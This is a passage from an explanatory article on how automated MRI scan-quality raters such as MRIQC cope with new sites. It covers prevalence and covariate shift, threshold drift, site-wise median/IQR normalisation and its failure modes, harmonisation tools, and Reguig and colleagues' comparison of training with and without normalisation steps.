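Retraining on local scans helps only if the fault changes at least one metric. If a small patch of missing brain leaves all 64 metrics in their usual range, the forest can't learn to detect it from more examples.

### The patients differ

Several MRIQC metrics compare a brain with a typical adult one. Esteban and colleagues give the normal shares of fluid, white matter and grey matter as about 20%, 45% and 35%, and other metrics measure how well each tissue overlaps with a standard template. A person with dementia has lost brain tissue and has more fluid in its place, so these values differ from normal even in a perfect scan.

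Disease also changes the brightness statistics. Small white-matter lesions, which are common in old age, look dark on a T1-weighted scan and widen the spread of brightness in white matter. If they raise that spread from 6 to 9 in the still scan from the earlier example, CJV rises from 0.47 to 0.57 and CNR falls from 2.9 to about 2.5, even though the patient did not move.

Infants are the hardest case. In a newborn, grey matter is brighter than white matter on a T1-weighted scan. The order reverses during the first year, and for some months in between the two tissues look almost the same. CNR and CJV both depend on the difference in brightness between the tissues, so when that difference is close to zero, CNR falls towards zero and CJV becomes very large. A sharp scan of a six-month-old can therefore have worse values than a badly blurred scan of an adult.

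Metrics can be designed to react less to the patient. CAT12 leaves out the parts of the brain that ageing usually alters, and Dahnke and colleagues found its ratings robust to simulated thinning of the cortex by up to 1 mm and to real stroke lesions. The Mannheim results fit this, as Raoul and colleagues found that people with schizophrenia scored only 0.003 worse than healthy volunteers, and only in the 1 mm scans. The rating also worsened very slightly with age in men but not in women. The team suggests that changes in the brain may be responsible, but people with schizophrenia also tend to move more, and the rating can't separate the two explanations because it responds to movement. The results did not change when they removed another 14 scans with visible movement, but smaller movements may remain.

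### The share of bad scans changes

A rater's rejections can be much less trustworthy at a new site even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. For example, a rater might have a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90 at two sites, where experts would reject 30% and 5% of the scans. Experts would agree with about 77% of its rejections at the first site, but only about 30% at the second.

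| Per 1,000 scans | 30% are bad | 5% are bad |
|---|---|---|
| Bad scans | 300 | 50 |
| Bad scans the rater rejects | 240 | 40 |
| Good scans the rater rejects | 70 | 95 |
| Rejections that are right | 240 of 310 (77%) | 40 of 135 (30%) |
| Accepted scans that are bad | 60 of 690 (9%) | 10 of 865 (1%) |

At the site with few bad scans, seven in ten rejections are mistakes. The rater has not become worse at telling good from bad. There are simply so many good scans that a tenth of them outnumber all the bad ones. In general, if p is the share of bad scans, the share of rejections that are right is

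(sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

Experts rejected 31% of the scans in ABIDE but only 7% of those that Mortamet and colleagues used. Because so few of those 7%-rejected scans were bad, many of the QI1 cut-off's rejections were wrong. If 30% of the scans had been bad, about three in four rejections would have been correct at the same error rates.

The best threshold also changes. Suppose 30% of scans at the original site are bad, and a score of 0.5 there means a 50% chance that the scan is bad. At a site where only 5% are bad, the odds shrink by a factor of (0.05/0.95) / (0.30/0.70), or about 0.12, so the same score means a chance of about 11%. To reject only scans that are more likely bad than good, the new site would have to raise its threshold to about 0.89. This correction requires no retraining, but it is valid only if the scores were accurate at the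 original site and only the share of bad scans has changed.

*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) examines how changes in the share of positive cases affect 30 medical image classification tasks. In its example, the classifier and its sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but the Matthews correlation coefficient, a summary score based on true and false positives and negatives, falls from 0.70 to 0.56. The paper recommends estimating the share of positive cases at the new site, recalibrating the classifier's scores, and then choosing a new decision rule.

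### The scores slide past the threshold

The scanner in the earlier example, which lowers every score without changing their order, causes threshold shift. The rater ranks the scans as well as before, so its AUC stays the same, but it misses more bad scans because the fixed cut-off is no longer in the right place.

The AUC depends only on which scan of each pair scores worse, so it stays the same when a new scanner changes the scores but preserves their order. If the scanner squared every score, for instance, a rater that rejects scans scoring above 0.5 would accept every bad scan that used to score between 0.5 and 0.71, because 0.71 squared is about 0.5.

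The clearest measurements come from disease detection. In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) trained a network to find breast cancer in mammograms. They set its threshold so that sensitivity and specificity were equal on scans from one manufacturer's machines, then applied it to scans from three other manufacturers. The AUC carried over to all three, but the balance between sensitivity and specificity shifted substantially. On one of the machines, Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity, minus 1) was 0.30 and rose to 0.65 after the team corrected the scores. On the other two, it was about 0.6 both before and after correction, because the shift had raised either sensitivity or specificity about as much as it lowered the other. Youden's index can therefore hide a threshold shift even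 though it depends on the threshold. The balance also changed immediately when the team simulated a software update that sharpened the images.

Their correction needs no expert labels. It adjusts the new site's scores until their distribution matches the one at the original site, and 250 patients were enough to do this well. Its serious weakness for quality raters is that matching the distributions makes the rater reject the same share of scans everywhere. The rater in the table rejects 31% of scans at the site with many bad ones. If the correction forced it to reject 31% at the site where only 5% are bad, at least 26 of every 31 rejections would be wrong. The method suits breast screening, where the share of cancers was about 2% at all the sites, but scan quality varies far more between sites.

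Another approach is to calibrate the scores, so that about 80% of the scans with a score of 0.8 really are bad. But calibration holds up poorly at new sites. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks, four of them medical, with changes of scanner, staining, population or disease frequency. Averaging several models and starting from a large pretrained model both helped. For single models, adding a few unrelated pictures of textures to the calibration data also helped. But better calibration at new sites often came with worse calibration at the original one.

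*MVC-Bench* (2026) tested whether developers could use familiar medical images to choose the calibration method that would work best on images from elsewhere. It ranked seven methods on both kinds of images for eight underlying models. In 30 comparisons, the average correlation between the two rankings was −0.06, and none of the correlations was significantly positive. So results on familiar images did not predict which method would work best at a new site.

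Even good calibration may not correct a quality rater's decisions. Most of the methods that Roschewitz and colleagues tested in 2025 adjust how confident a model is without changing which class it picks. A bad scan that scored 0.45 may then score 0.48, but the rater still accepts it at a threshold of 0.5. Setting the right threshold for a site requires either expert labels from that site or a safe assumption about its share of bad scans. Reguig and colleagues have examined thresholds site by site in the French brain MRI data.

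### The standard terms, and what shows up without new labels

Statisticians describe these failures by what has changed between training and use. *Covariate shift* is a change in the inputs, while the correct label for any given input stays the same. *Label shift*, or prevalence shift, is a change in the proportions of good and bad scans, while each kind looks the same as before. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) treats these as the two most important types. In a third type, the correct label for a given input changes.

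| What goes wrong | Standard term | Can a site notice it without new expert labels? |
|---|---|---|
| Metrics move, quality does not | Covariate shift in the images; changed link for the metrics | Yes, by comparing metrics or images with the training data |
| Background metrics lose their meaning | The same | Yes, often from values such as −1 or from the processing history |
| New kind of artifact | Covariate shift, beyond the range of the training data | Only if it is common and alters the metrics or image features |
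| Different patients | Covariate shift | Yes, but it is hard to tell from a scanner change without patient records |
| Different share of bad scans | Label shift | Often, from the distribution of scores |
| Scores slide past the threshold | A result of the other changes | The slide, yes; the right new threshold, usually not |

The first two rows have two terms because the type of shift depends on whether the input is the image or the metrics computed from it. An expert would accept a still scan from the low-contrast hospital, as at any other site, so the link between image and label has not changed. The forest's input is only the metrics, and their link to the label has changed: a CNR of 2.0 usually meant a spoiled scan in the training data but means a good one at this hospital. Giving more weight to training scans with a similar CNR, a common remedy for covariate shift, would make the forest's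 ratings worse.

In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) tested how well software can detect a shift and identify its type without new labels. They used chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs. One test compares a model's scores at the new site with its scores on reference data. It detected changes in disease prevalence well, but with 250 mammography exams it caught only 25% of scanner changes. The other test compares general image features extracted by a separate network. It caught at least 80% of those scanner changes with most of the networks they tried.

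The two tests together can also identify the kind of shift. The software estimates the class proportions at the new site from the scores, then resamples the reference data to match them and compares the image features again. If the difference disappears, only the proportions had changed; otherwise, the images themselves have changed. With 500 new images, the method correctly identified a pure prevalence shift 85% of the time and a pure scanner shift 89% of the time. False alarms stayed near 5% in most of the data.

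If a quality rater suddenly rejects twice as many scans at a new hospital, the patients may be moving more or the scanner may be shifting the scores. Adjusting the threshold to the new share of bad scans is right in the first case but harmful in the second. Roschewitz and colleagues warn that correcting for label shift can badly damage calibration when the real cause is a change in the images. Their method can't distinguish a new scanner from a new patient population, but a hospital can usually check its own records to find out which has changed.

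A shift alarm does not measure accuracy. The images can change substantially without affecting the rater's decisions, and a rare new artifact can appear without triggering the alarm. The alarm cannot detect changes in the labelling rules, because they leave the images and the rater's scores unchanged. *Causality matters in medical imaging* calls this annotation shift and concludes that correcting it may require experts to relabel at least some of the scans.

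## How does site-wise normalisation work when the site is new?

The usual remedy for metrics that shift between scanners is to compare each scan with others from the same site. The software converts each metric into a distance from the site's typical value, so a contrast-to-noise ratio of 2.0 counts as ordinary at a low-contrast hospital and as poor at a high-contrast one. This is easy for the sites that supplied the training scans, but a new site has no typical value yet.

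### The calculation

Esteban and colleagues take the median as a site's typical value and the interquartile range as its spread. The interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the values, from the point that a quarter of the scans fall below to the point that three quarters fall below. For a scan with metric value x, the scaled value is

z = (x − site median) / site interquartile range

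A z of 0 means the scan is typical of its site, and a z of 2 means it lies two ranges above the median.

To see why this removes a constant site effect, let q be the value a scan would have had on some reference scanner. Suppose that the scanner at this site multiplies every value by a positive number b and adds a, so that x = a + bq. The site's median is then a + b × median(q), its range is b × range(q), and

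z = (a + bq − a − b × median(q)) / (b × range(q)) = (q − median(q)) / range(q)

Both a and b have dropped out. The invented low-contrast hospital is an example. Its pulse timing cuts the contrast between grey and white matter by a third and leaves the spreads unchanged, which multiplies every CJV by 1.5 and every CNR by two thirds. Scaling removes both effects exactly, but it does not do so for every site effect. If a scanner's software smooths noisy images more than clean ones, it compresses the poor-quality end of the scale, and no single a and b can describe that change.

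The calculation needs only the metric values and the site each scan came from, not expert labels. Scikit-learn's *RobustScaler*, the standard Python implementation, accepts labels to keep its interface uniform but ignores them. A hospital could therefore normalise its first few hundred scans before anyone had looked at them.

The median and the interquartile range suit site-wise normalisation because extreme values from bad scans affect them little. If five scans have values of 0.38, 0.39, 0.40, 0.41 and 1.20, the mean is 0.56, higher than four of the five, while the median is 0.40. MRIQC can also centre without scaling, or scale without centring. Esteban and colleagues let cross-validation choose, and the final model used both. In a NeuroStars forum reply, they gave a slightly different account, in which a random forest needed only site-wise scaling by the standard deviation, while support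 vector machines also need centring.

According to Reguig and colleagues, MRIQC scales only 36 chosen metrics. These include CNR, CJV, EFC, the blur measures and most of the tissue brightness statistics, but not QI1, QI2, the background air statistics or the proportion of each tissue. Any site effect on QI2, the classifier's most important metric, therefore reaches the forest uncorrected.

### Where a new site's median and range come from

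According to the forum reply, the site is information "you don't usually have" when the classifier is in use. Software can handle this missing information in several ways.

The software can compute the median and range from the new site's own scans. This is site-wise normalisation in the strict sense, and it works if there are enough scans and the software has a record of which ones come from the same site.

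Whole-batch normalisation treats all scans submitted together as if they came from one site. Reguig and colleagues report that this is the default in MRIQC 0.16.1 for any site that has no stored values from training. If all the scans in the batch come from one scanner, the result is the same as with site-wise normalisation. The results differ when the batch mixes scanners or contains only a few scans.

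Leave-one-site-out tests can't show that difference because each test batch comes from exactly one site, which is the best case for whole-batch normalisation. Their results are a fair guide for a hospital that submits several hundred scans from one machine, but a much poorer one for a clinic that submits five scans a day or a consortium that submits scans from twenty scanners at once.

Machine learning pipelines ordinarily reuse the training statistics. By default, scikit-learn's scaler stores the median and range of the training data and applies them to all later data. Each scan's result then depends on that scan alone. But subtracting the same number from every scan and dividing by the same number cannot remove a difference between two scanners. For a forest, this is equivalent to no normalisation, because the cut-points move with the values.

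*WebMRIQC* (2026) also compares new scans with outside data. It is a browser version of MRIQC meant for places with few resources, and it reports each metric as a percentile within a reference population of openly available research scans. A scan from a 1.5-tesla clinical machine can therefore rank low because research scanners are better, even if nothing went wrong during the scan. The tool's developers want to add local reference populations as these become available, which would bring the percentile closer to a site-wise value.

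Finally, the software can skip normalisation at a new site, but only if the model was also trained without it. Otherwise, a forest that learned to reject scans with a scaled value above 1.5 would pass every scan from a site whose raw values lie between 0.4 and 0.7.

The version determines which of these a user gets. According to MRIQC's changelog, *What's new*, release 22.0.0 moved the classifier into a separate package, MRIQC-learn, in May 2022. The whole-batch default that Reguig and colleagues describe therefore belongs to the older, bundled classifier. That classifier is still in use, and Bhalerao and colleagues ran version 0.15.1 for their 2025 comparison. If 0.15.1 treats unknown sites as 0.16.1 does, some of their verdicts could have depended on whether they submitted their 11 groups of scans together or one at a time. Anyone installing a rater should check how that exact version handles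 a site name it doesn't recognise, and published comparisons should report how the scans were batched.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a higher value of a metric means a worse scan, and a rater rejects a scan when the scaled value exceeds 1.5. The rater was trained at site A, where the median is 0.40 and the range is 0.08, so the rater's cut-off in raw units is 0.40 + 1.5 × 0.08 = 0.52.

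Site B has a different protocol. Its good scans have a median of 0.55 and the same range, 0.08. Without normalisation, the rater rejects a good scan from B with a value of 0.56, because 0.56 is above 0.52. It rejects most other good scans from B too. Normalised with B's own median and range, the scan scores (0.56 − 0.55) / 0.08 = 0.13, and the rater accepts it.

The table shows this scan and two bad ones under each way of getting the median and range. Each bad scan lies 0.14 above the median of the good scans at its own site.

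| Source of the median and range | Good scan from B (0.56) | Bad scan from B (0.69) | Bad scan from A (0.54) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scan's own site | 0.13, accept | 1.75, reject | 1.75, reject |
| A and B pooled | 0.57, accept | 1.43, accept | 0.43, accept |
| Training site A | 2.00, reject | 3.63, reject | 1.75, reject |
| No scaling, cut-off 0.52 | reject | reject | reject |

Only scaling with values from the scan's own site gives three correct verdicts. Reusing site A's values necessarily gives the same verdicts as no scaling, and using pooled values leads to every scan being accepted.

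### Too many bad scans

The values for site B came from its good scans. In practice, nobody has sorted a new site's scans yet, so the software computes the median and range from good and bad ones together. This does little harm if bad scans are rare.

Suppose site C has a scanner just like A's, so its good scans also centre on 0.40 with a range of 0.08. But half of its scans are ruined, and these centre on 0.62. The median of all the scans is 0.51 and the range is 0.22. A ruined scan at 0.62 scores (0.62 − 0.51) / 0.22 = 0.5, and the rater accepts it. Normalised against the good scans alone, it would have scored 2.75. At site C, the rater would reject only scans with a value above 0.84.

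Site-wise normalisation starts to fail well before half the scans are ruined. If the good and ruined scans each follow a bell curve with a range of 0.08, the typical ruined scan scores as follows.

| Share of ruined scans | Site median | Site range | Scaled value of a ruined scan at 0.62 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.08 | 2.75 | reject |
| 10% | 0.41 | 0.09 | 2.3 | reject |
| 20% | 0.42 | 0.12 | 1.7 | reject |
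| 30% | 0.43 | 0.19 | 1.0 | accept |
| 50% | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.5 | accept |

The median barely changes until a large share of the scans are ruined. The range changes much sooner, because it depends on the value that a quarter of the scans exceed. Once the ruined scans approach a quarter of the total, that value moves into the gap between the two groups and then into the ruined group. In this example, the verdict changes when somewhat more than a fifth of the scans are ruined. Experts rejected more than a quarter of the scans in both DS030 and ABIDE, so real collections reach this level. The CAT12 toolbox has a variant that uses an upper quartile instead of the median.

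### Mixed batches

Pooling fails for a similar reason. Suppose a study submits equal numbers of scans from A and B without site labels. The pooled median is 0.475, which is typical of neither site, and the pooled range is 0.15, which mostly reflects the distance between the scanners. The bad scan from A at 0.54 scores 0.43 and passes, though it would score 1.75 if normalised against A alone. Scans from either site are now rejected only above 0.70. That threshold is 3.75 ranges above the median at A but less than 2 at B, so it is much looser for A, the site with the lower values.

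Real differences can be much larger than this. The researcher whose question prompted the NeuroStars reply had run MRIQC on two sets of functional MRI scans, which record brain activity over time. The background metric FBER averaged about 27,400 in one set and about 600 in the other. If someone pooled the two sets in equal numbers, the quartiles would fall near those averages, giving an interquartile range of about 26,800. A scan in the second set whose FBER dropped from 600 to 200, more than three standard deviations for that set, would move by only 0.015 on the pooled scale. In effect, the metric would only tell the rater which dataset the scan came from.

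### Very small batches

A single scan can't be normalised using only its own values. Its value for each metric is also the median, so the numerator is zero, and a single value has no spread, so the denominator is zero too. If a program divides by 1 instead to avoid an error, every scaled metric is 0 and the scan looks typical however bad it is. This matters most while the patient is still in the scanner and the scan can be repeated, which is when a quality rater would be most useful.

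Two scans are hardly better than one. The median is halfway between them, and with the usual quartile interpolation the interquartile range is half the distance between them. One scan therefore scores +1 and the other −1 on every metric on which they differ, so neither can reach the cut-off of 1.5, whatever the images look like.

The estimates improve slowly as the batch grows. For a metric that follows a bell curve, the typical error in the interquartile range is about 26% with 20 scans and 12% with 100. At site A, a range that came out 26% too small would lower the raw cut-off from 0.52 to about 0.49. That shift is tolerable for scans that are clearly good or clearly ruined, but it will change some verdicts on scans near the cut-off.

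### The same scan, a different verdict

In the pooled example, the rater rejected the scan at 0.54 when it was processed only with other scans from A, but accepted the unchanged scan when scans from B were included. A researcher who reruns a rater after adding a new batch of participants may therefore find that some earlier decisions have changed, and two laboratories that process the same scan alongside different scans may reach different decisions about it.

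Geneticists met this problem earlier, in classifiers that predict the course of a cancer from the activity of many genes. In *Microarray Based Diagnosis Profits from Better Documentation of Gene Expression Signatures*, Kostka and Spang (2008) describe one such classifier's predictions for a breast cancer patient. It predicted no relapse when they normalised her data together with the rest of the study, but a relapse when they normalised her data separately, as another hospital would have to. They repeated the comparison in eight cancer studies, each time building a classifier on 20 to 40 patients and applying it to others. The two methods gave different diagnoses for 18% of patients in the median study and 30% in the worst. All the patients in each comparison came from the same study, so differences between laboratories did not cause the disagreement.

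Their remedy was to publish the normalisation values with the classifier, so that an outside hospital puts each new patient on the original study's scale. The median disagreement fell to 1%. Leek (2015), in *A surprisingly tricky issue when using genomic signatures for personalized medicine*, describes a simpler form of the same issue, in which the software subtracts each gene's average over the samples being tested before it applies the prediction rule. A patient's prediction then depends on which other patients are in the test.

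Publishing fixed values from the training sites makes a quality rater's verdicts repeatable, but it leaves the site effect in place, so the good scan from B would be rejected every time. A site can get repeatable verdicts and also correct for the site effect by computing its own median and range once, from a first batch of perhaps a hundred scans, and storing them for all later scans. *Package 'bapred'*, the manual for a set of gene-data tools in the statistical language R, describes a related "addon" mode, which corrects a new batch after the training data have already been corrected. The site would have to recompute its stored values after a new coil, a software update or a change of protocol, and a first batch with an unusual number of bad scans would distort every later verdict.

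### The assumption underneath

Site-wise normalisation assumes that sites have a similar mix of good and bad scans, and similar patients. Scaling converts each measurement to (q − median(q)) / range(q), where q is the value without site effects. Two scans from different sites with the same scaled value are therefore equally good only if the median and range of q are the same at both sites.

If 30% of scans were ruined at every site, training would place the cut-off lower, and the rater would still work. It becomes unreliable when the share of ruined scans at the new site is higher or lower than at the training sites. In the example above, a sensible raw cut-off is 0.51, halfway between the good and the ruined scans, which wrongly rejects about 3% of the good ones. At a training site where 30% of scans are ruined, this corresponds to a scaled value of 0.41. A new site with the same scanner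 and no ruined scans has a median of 0.40 and a range of 0.08, so the same scaled value corresponds to a raw value of only 0.433. The rater would reject about 29% of the new site's good scans.

Patients' anatomy also shifts the metrics, as white-matter lesions do with CJV. If every patient at a memory clinic had such lesions, scaling would remove the shift, as it should. If only half did, the site's range would widen, and the scaled values of spoiled scans would fall towards the normal range.

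Site-wise normalisation also removes differences caused by a fault that affects every scan, just as it removes harmless scanner differences. Suppose that B's values are 0.15 higher than A's because one element of B's head coil is broken. The raw and scaled metric values would be the same as in the worked example, so the rater would pass the scans as normal for the site. Telling the two cases apart requires looking at the images or using an outside reference, such as the one in *WebMRIQC*.

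### Deleting the metrics that identify the site

MRIQC also removes metrics that help identify the site, a step that needs no data from the new site. During training, the software fits a classifier to predict the site from the metrics, using extremely randomised trees, a relative of the random forest that picks its candidate cut-points at random. It deletes the metric that contributed most to the prediction and refits the classifier, repeating this until it has deleted a set maximum number of metrics or the classifier can no longer identify the site. The rater then trains on the remaining metrics. Because the deletions are fixed in advance, they work the same way however many scans the new site has.

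In the final 2017 model, this step deleted 14 of the 64 metrics, all from the 28 that the software does not scale. Six were the image dimensions and voxel sizes, which describe the protocol almost directly. The others were the two measures of uneven brightness, five statistics of the background air, and the ratio of white-matter brightness to the brightest parts of the image. The step kept all 36 scaled metrics, which suggests that scaling had already removed much of the site information in them. A third step, which removes metrics that carry little more information than a column of random numbers, was part of the best model in cross-validation, but Esteban and colleagues did not list it among the final model's steps.

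Deleting image dimensions loses little useful information, since they don't measure whether a patient moved. But uneven brightness is a real fault, and without those two measures the forest has to detect it through its effects on other metrics, such as CJV. The loss can be much greater when a metric identifies a site because the site really does produce more bad scans. At the invented hospital with restless children, where experts reject 60% of scans, a perfect measure of head movement would be one of the best clues to the site, so this step would tend to delete it.

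Low accuracy in predicting an image's site is weak evidence that a correction has worked. *Harmonization in Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (2025), a survey of methods for making scans from different machines comparable, warns that excessive correction can lower this accuracy by removing real biological differences along with site effects. *Frozen Site-Probe Accuracy Is Not a Standalone Harmonization Score* reports an extreme case, in which blurring the images was enough to cut a site classifier's balanced accuracy to 0.07, close to guessing. Blurring would be a useless correction for a quality rater, since blur is one of the faults the rater is meant to find.

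The same study found that a site classifier's score can also fall while the images keep their site information. A classifier trained on the original images identified the site with a balanced accuracy of 0.92, but this fell to between 0.33 and 0.45 on images altered by three harmonisation methods. New classifiers trained on the altered images scored 0.87 to 0.91. MRIQC avoids the mistake of relying on an old classifier by fitting a new one after every deletion, though it may still stop at the set maximum with some site information left. Classifiers could identify the site from head outlines alone with a balanced accuracy of 0.73 to 0.86, so some of that information may lie in the shape and position of the head, which tissue shares and template overlap could partly reflect.

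### ComBat and Neuroharmony

Two better-known tools, ComBat and Neuroharmony, are designed to make brain measurements such as regional volumes comparable across scanners. Like site-wise normalisation, ComBat estimates an additive and a multiplicative correction for each scanner, but it uses a Bayesian regression that can preserve differences due to age, sex or diagnosis. It also needs a representative sample from every scanner, so it has the same problem with new sites. Applying it to quality metrics while preserving the difference between good and bad scans would require quality labels, which the rater is meant to produce. In *Neuroharmony*, Garcia-Dias, Scarpazza and colleagues (2020) removed the need for a sample from each new scanner when correcting volumes. They ran ComBat on the brain volumes of 15,026 healthy people from 62 scanners, with at least five people per scanner, and then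 trained a model to predict ComBat's corrections from each scan's MRIQC metrics. The model can correct the volumes from a single scan on a scanner it has never encountered, because the metrics carry the scanner information that site-wise normalisation tries to remove. But it outputs corrected volumes, not quality ratings, and Garcia-Dias and colleagues used MRIQC's own classifier to discard poor scans before training.

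## Does normalisation help on unseen sites?

Site-wise normalisation exactly cancels constant offsets and multipliers, but real sites also differ in other ways, so only tests on scans from new sites can show whether it makes a rater more accurate. The two main results conflict. In 2017, Esteban and colleagues ran a search over versions of MRIQC with and without normalisation, and the selected version included it. In 2022, Reguig and colleagues switched off normalisation and the related steps, and the AUC on outside data rose in nearly every comparison.

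The 2017 result is weaker evidence for normalisation than it looks. The combination of settings with the highest average AUC on ABIDE centred and scaled the metrics within each site, but the search doesn't show how much this normalisation contributed. The conditions were also ideal for normalisation, because each left-out site arrived as a complete batch of scans. The final test on DS030 gave an AUC of 0.71 but used only the winning settings, so we don't know what the same forest would have scored on raw metrics.

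### Training with and without the steps

Reguig and colleagues had far more data, with 9,037 scans from the French CATI collection as well as ABIDE and DS030. They trained MRIQC's random forest on four different sets.

| Training set | Scans | Sites | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABIDE | 1,102 | 17 | 1 |
| CENIR, the Paris Brain Institute's scanning platform | 2,189 | 3 | 16 |
| CATI subset | 2,189 | 60 | 35 |
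| Full CATI training set | 4,111 | 60 | 35 |

CENIR belongs to the CATI network, but the team kept its scans out of the two CATI training sets. They also set aside 2,737 scans from the same 60 sites for testing. CATI's experts graded scans from 0 to 4, and the team counted only grades above 2 as good. By that threshold, 13% of the scans were bad. For ABIDE, the team used later labels, in which a third expert had settled the doubtful cases. Under these labels, 14% of ABIDE scans were bad, compared with 31% under the 2017 labels.

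The team trained each forest twice. In the first version, a search chose among four steps: centring metrics within each site, scaling them within each site, deleting metrics that identify the site, and deleting metrics no more informative than noise. The second version used none of these steps. The table gives the AUC with and then without the steps, for the models whose settings the search chose by leaving out one site at a time.

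| Trained on | Tested on ABIDE | Tested on DS030 | Tested on CENIR | Tested on CATI test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABIDE | – | 0.71 → 0.72 | 0.74 → 0.79 | 0.66 → 0.70 |
| CENIR | 0.76 → 0.77 | 0.71 → 0.76 | – | 0.74 → 0.76 |
| CATI subset | 0.71 → 0.82 | 0.70 → 0.77 | 0.80 → 0.85 | 0.80 → 0.84 |
| Full CATI set | 0.76 → 0.79 | 0.75 → 0.76 | 0.81 → 0.85 | 0.81 → 0.86 |

In all 14 pairs, the version without the steps had the higher AUC, by 0.01 to 0.11. The pairs are not independent, because they share training and test scans, and some of the differences are small. DS030 has only 75 bad scans, so an AUC near 0.75 has a standard error of almost 0.04, although two models tested on the same scans share part of that error. The gain from 0.71 to 0.82 on ABIDE is too large to dismiss as sampling error.

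The choice of training data also mattered. CENIR and the CATI subset contain the same number of scans, but without the steps, the forest trained on the subset scored 0.82 on ABIDE and the one trained on CENIR scored 0.77. The full CATI set, which has nearly twice as many scans from the same 60 sites as the subset, scored 0.79. Variety in scanners and patients seems to have helped more than the number of scans.

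### What the comparison removed

The search did not choose the same steps for every model, so "without the steps" meant different things. For ABIDE it had chosen centring and the deletion of 13 metrics that identified the site, so either could explain the change. For both CATI sets it had chosen only centring, so the jump from 0.71 to 0.82 comes from dropping one operation, the subtraction of a median. Only the CENIR model used both centring and scaling, the combination that performed best in 2017. The study is therefore much more informative about centring than about the full normalisation.

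Centring alone would leave part of a site effect in place. At the invented low-contrast hospital, every CJV is 1.5 times its normal value, and subtracting the median still leaves the values spread 1.5 times as widely as normal. This fits the ABIDE results, where 11 of the 13 site-identifying metrics that the search deleted had already been centred. Reguig and colleagues suspected that centring had failed to remove the site effect.

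How the software centred new sites matters even more. MRIQC 0.16.1 had no stored values for them, so it calculated them from the whole test set. When a CATI-trained forest rated ABIDE, the software subtracted a single median from the scans of all 17 sites. The forest had trained on metrics centred site by site, so it had learned to treat zero as typical of a scan's own scanner, when in the test zero was typical of ABIDE as a whole.

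In the earlier invented example, sites A and B had medians of 0.40 and 0.55, and a bad scan was 0.14 above its own site's median. Pooled centring subtracts 0.475 from both sites, so a typical good scan from B has a value of 0.075, about halfway to the value of a bad scan in training. A typical good scan from A has a value of −0.075, and a bad one only 0.065. Raw metrics avoid this mismatch because their scale is the same in training and testing.

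This could explain why the loss was largest on ABIDE, which has the strongest site effects of the datasets. If so, the result is evidence against MRIQC's default of normalising a mixed batch as one site, but not against normalising each new site by its own scans. ABIDE records the site of every scan, so Reguig and colleagues could have tested this with a third version that centred each of the 17 sites on its own median, but they did not include one.

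### Signs that pooling is not the whole story

Dropping the steps also improved the CATI subset's forest on DS030, from 0.70 to 0.77, although pooling should have done little harm there. The two DS030 scanners are the same model and used the same protocol, so their pooled median should be close to each scanner's own. One possible reason for the improvement is that 28% of DS030 scans were bad, about twice the share in the CATI data, which moves the median toward the bad scans and makes them look more ordinary. Another possible reason is the small number of bad scans.

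Dropping the steps also raised the AUC on the full CATI test set, from 0.81 to 0.86. This happened even though all 60 sites had supplied training scans, so the software had a stored median for each site and did not need to pool.

But this comparison may favour raw metrics unfairly, because the AUC is computed over all the scans together, so a rater scores higher if it also ranks one site's scans correctly against another's. Suppose two sites with identical scanners produce five scans each, and a higher metric value means a worse scan. Site A's values are 0.40, 0.42, 0.55, 0.58 and 0.60, and experts reject the last three. Site B's are 0.38, 0.40, 0.41, 0.43 and 0.56, and experts reject only the last. Every rejected scan has a higher value than every accepted one, so the AUC is 1.

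Centring subtracts 0.55 at site A and 0.41 at site B. The rejected scan at A goes from 0.55 to 0 and the accepted scan at B goes from 0.43 to 0.02, so the two swap order and the AUC falls to 0.94. The order within each site is unchanged, so centring has removed only the information that A really does produce more bad scans. Raw metrics keep this information, and they also let a forest recognise a site with many bad scans when the test sites are the training sites.

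The cross-validation scores inside each training set may be the closest substitute for the missing test. The paper describes the outer division only as a train/test split, but the ABIDE scores vary by ±0.13 between folds. Esteban and colleagues got ±0.15 when they left out whole sites and ±0.04 when they left out random parts of the data, so the folds were probably whole sites. In that case, the software normalised each left-out site using only that site's scans, and the average AUC depends only on the ranking within each site. The scores with and without the steps were 0.76 and 0.76 for ABIDE, 0.85 and 0.86 for CENIR, 0.84 and 0.85 for the CATI subset, and 0.79 and 0.84 for the full CATI set. If these scores reflect proper site-wise normalisation, it did not improve any of the four and lowered the score for the full CATI set by 0.05.

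These figures also reduce the apparent conflict with the 2017 study. In both studies, the search inside the training data selected some form of normalisation. Reguig and colleagues then tested models without it on outside data, and those did better. When two versions score almost the same, a search can easily pick the wrong one. The choice can also be unstable with only three sites, as in the CENIR models. When the search left out whole sites, it chose centring and scaling, and the forest scored 0.76 on ABIDE. When it left out random parts of the data, it chose scaling and the deletion of 17 metrics, and the forest scored 0.62. Without these steps, the two forests scored 0.77 and 0.78.

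Other studies are consistent with a limited benefit, though none of them compares the same rater with and without normalisation. Kaur and colleagues ran MRIQC's default procedure, which includes the normalisation steps as options in its model search, on one left-out ABIDE site at a time. Testing one site at a time is the best case for whole-batch normalisation, but balanced accuracy was above 0.5 at only 12 of the 17 sites. Bhalerao and colleagues rescaled every left-out site with the mean and spread of the training data, which is equivalent to no normalisation for a tree-based classifier like theirs. Their classifier still beat the ready-made MRIQC classifier at those sites on average, but it also had more suitable training data and more metrics.

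There is fairly good evidence against centring a mixed batch on one median. It is still unclear whether using a site's own median and range would help, but indirect evidence suggests that any gain over raw metrics is small when the training data are varied.

### The best threshold changes from site to site

A rater that ranks scans well still needs a cut-off. Reguig and colleagues took the scores that the ABIDE and full-CATI forests gave at the five largest sites of ABIDE and of the CATI test set, and found the threshold at each site that maximises Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity, minus 1).

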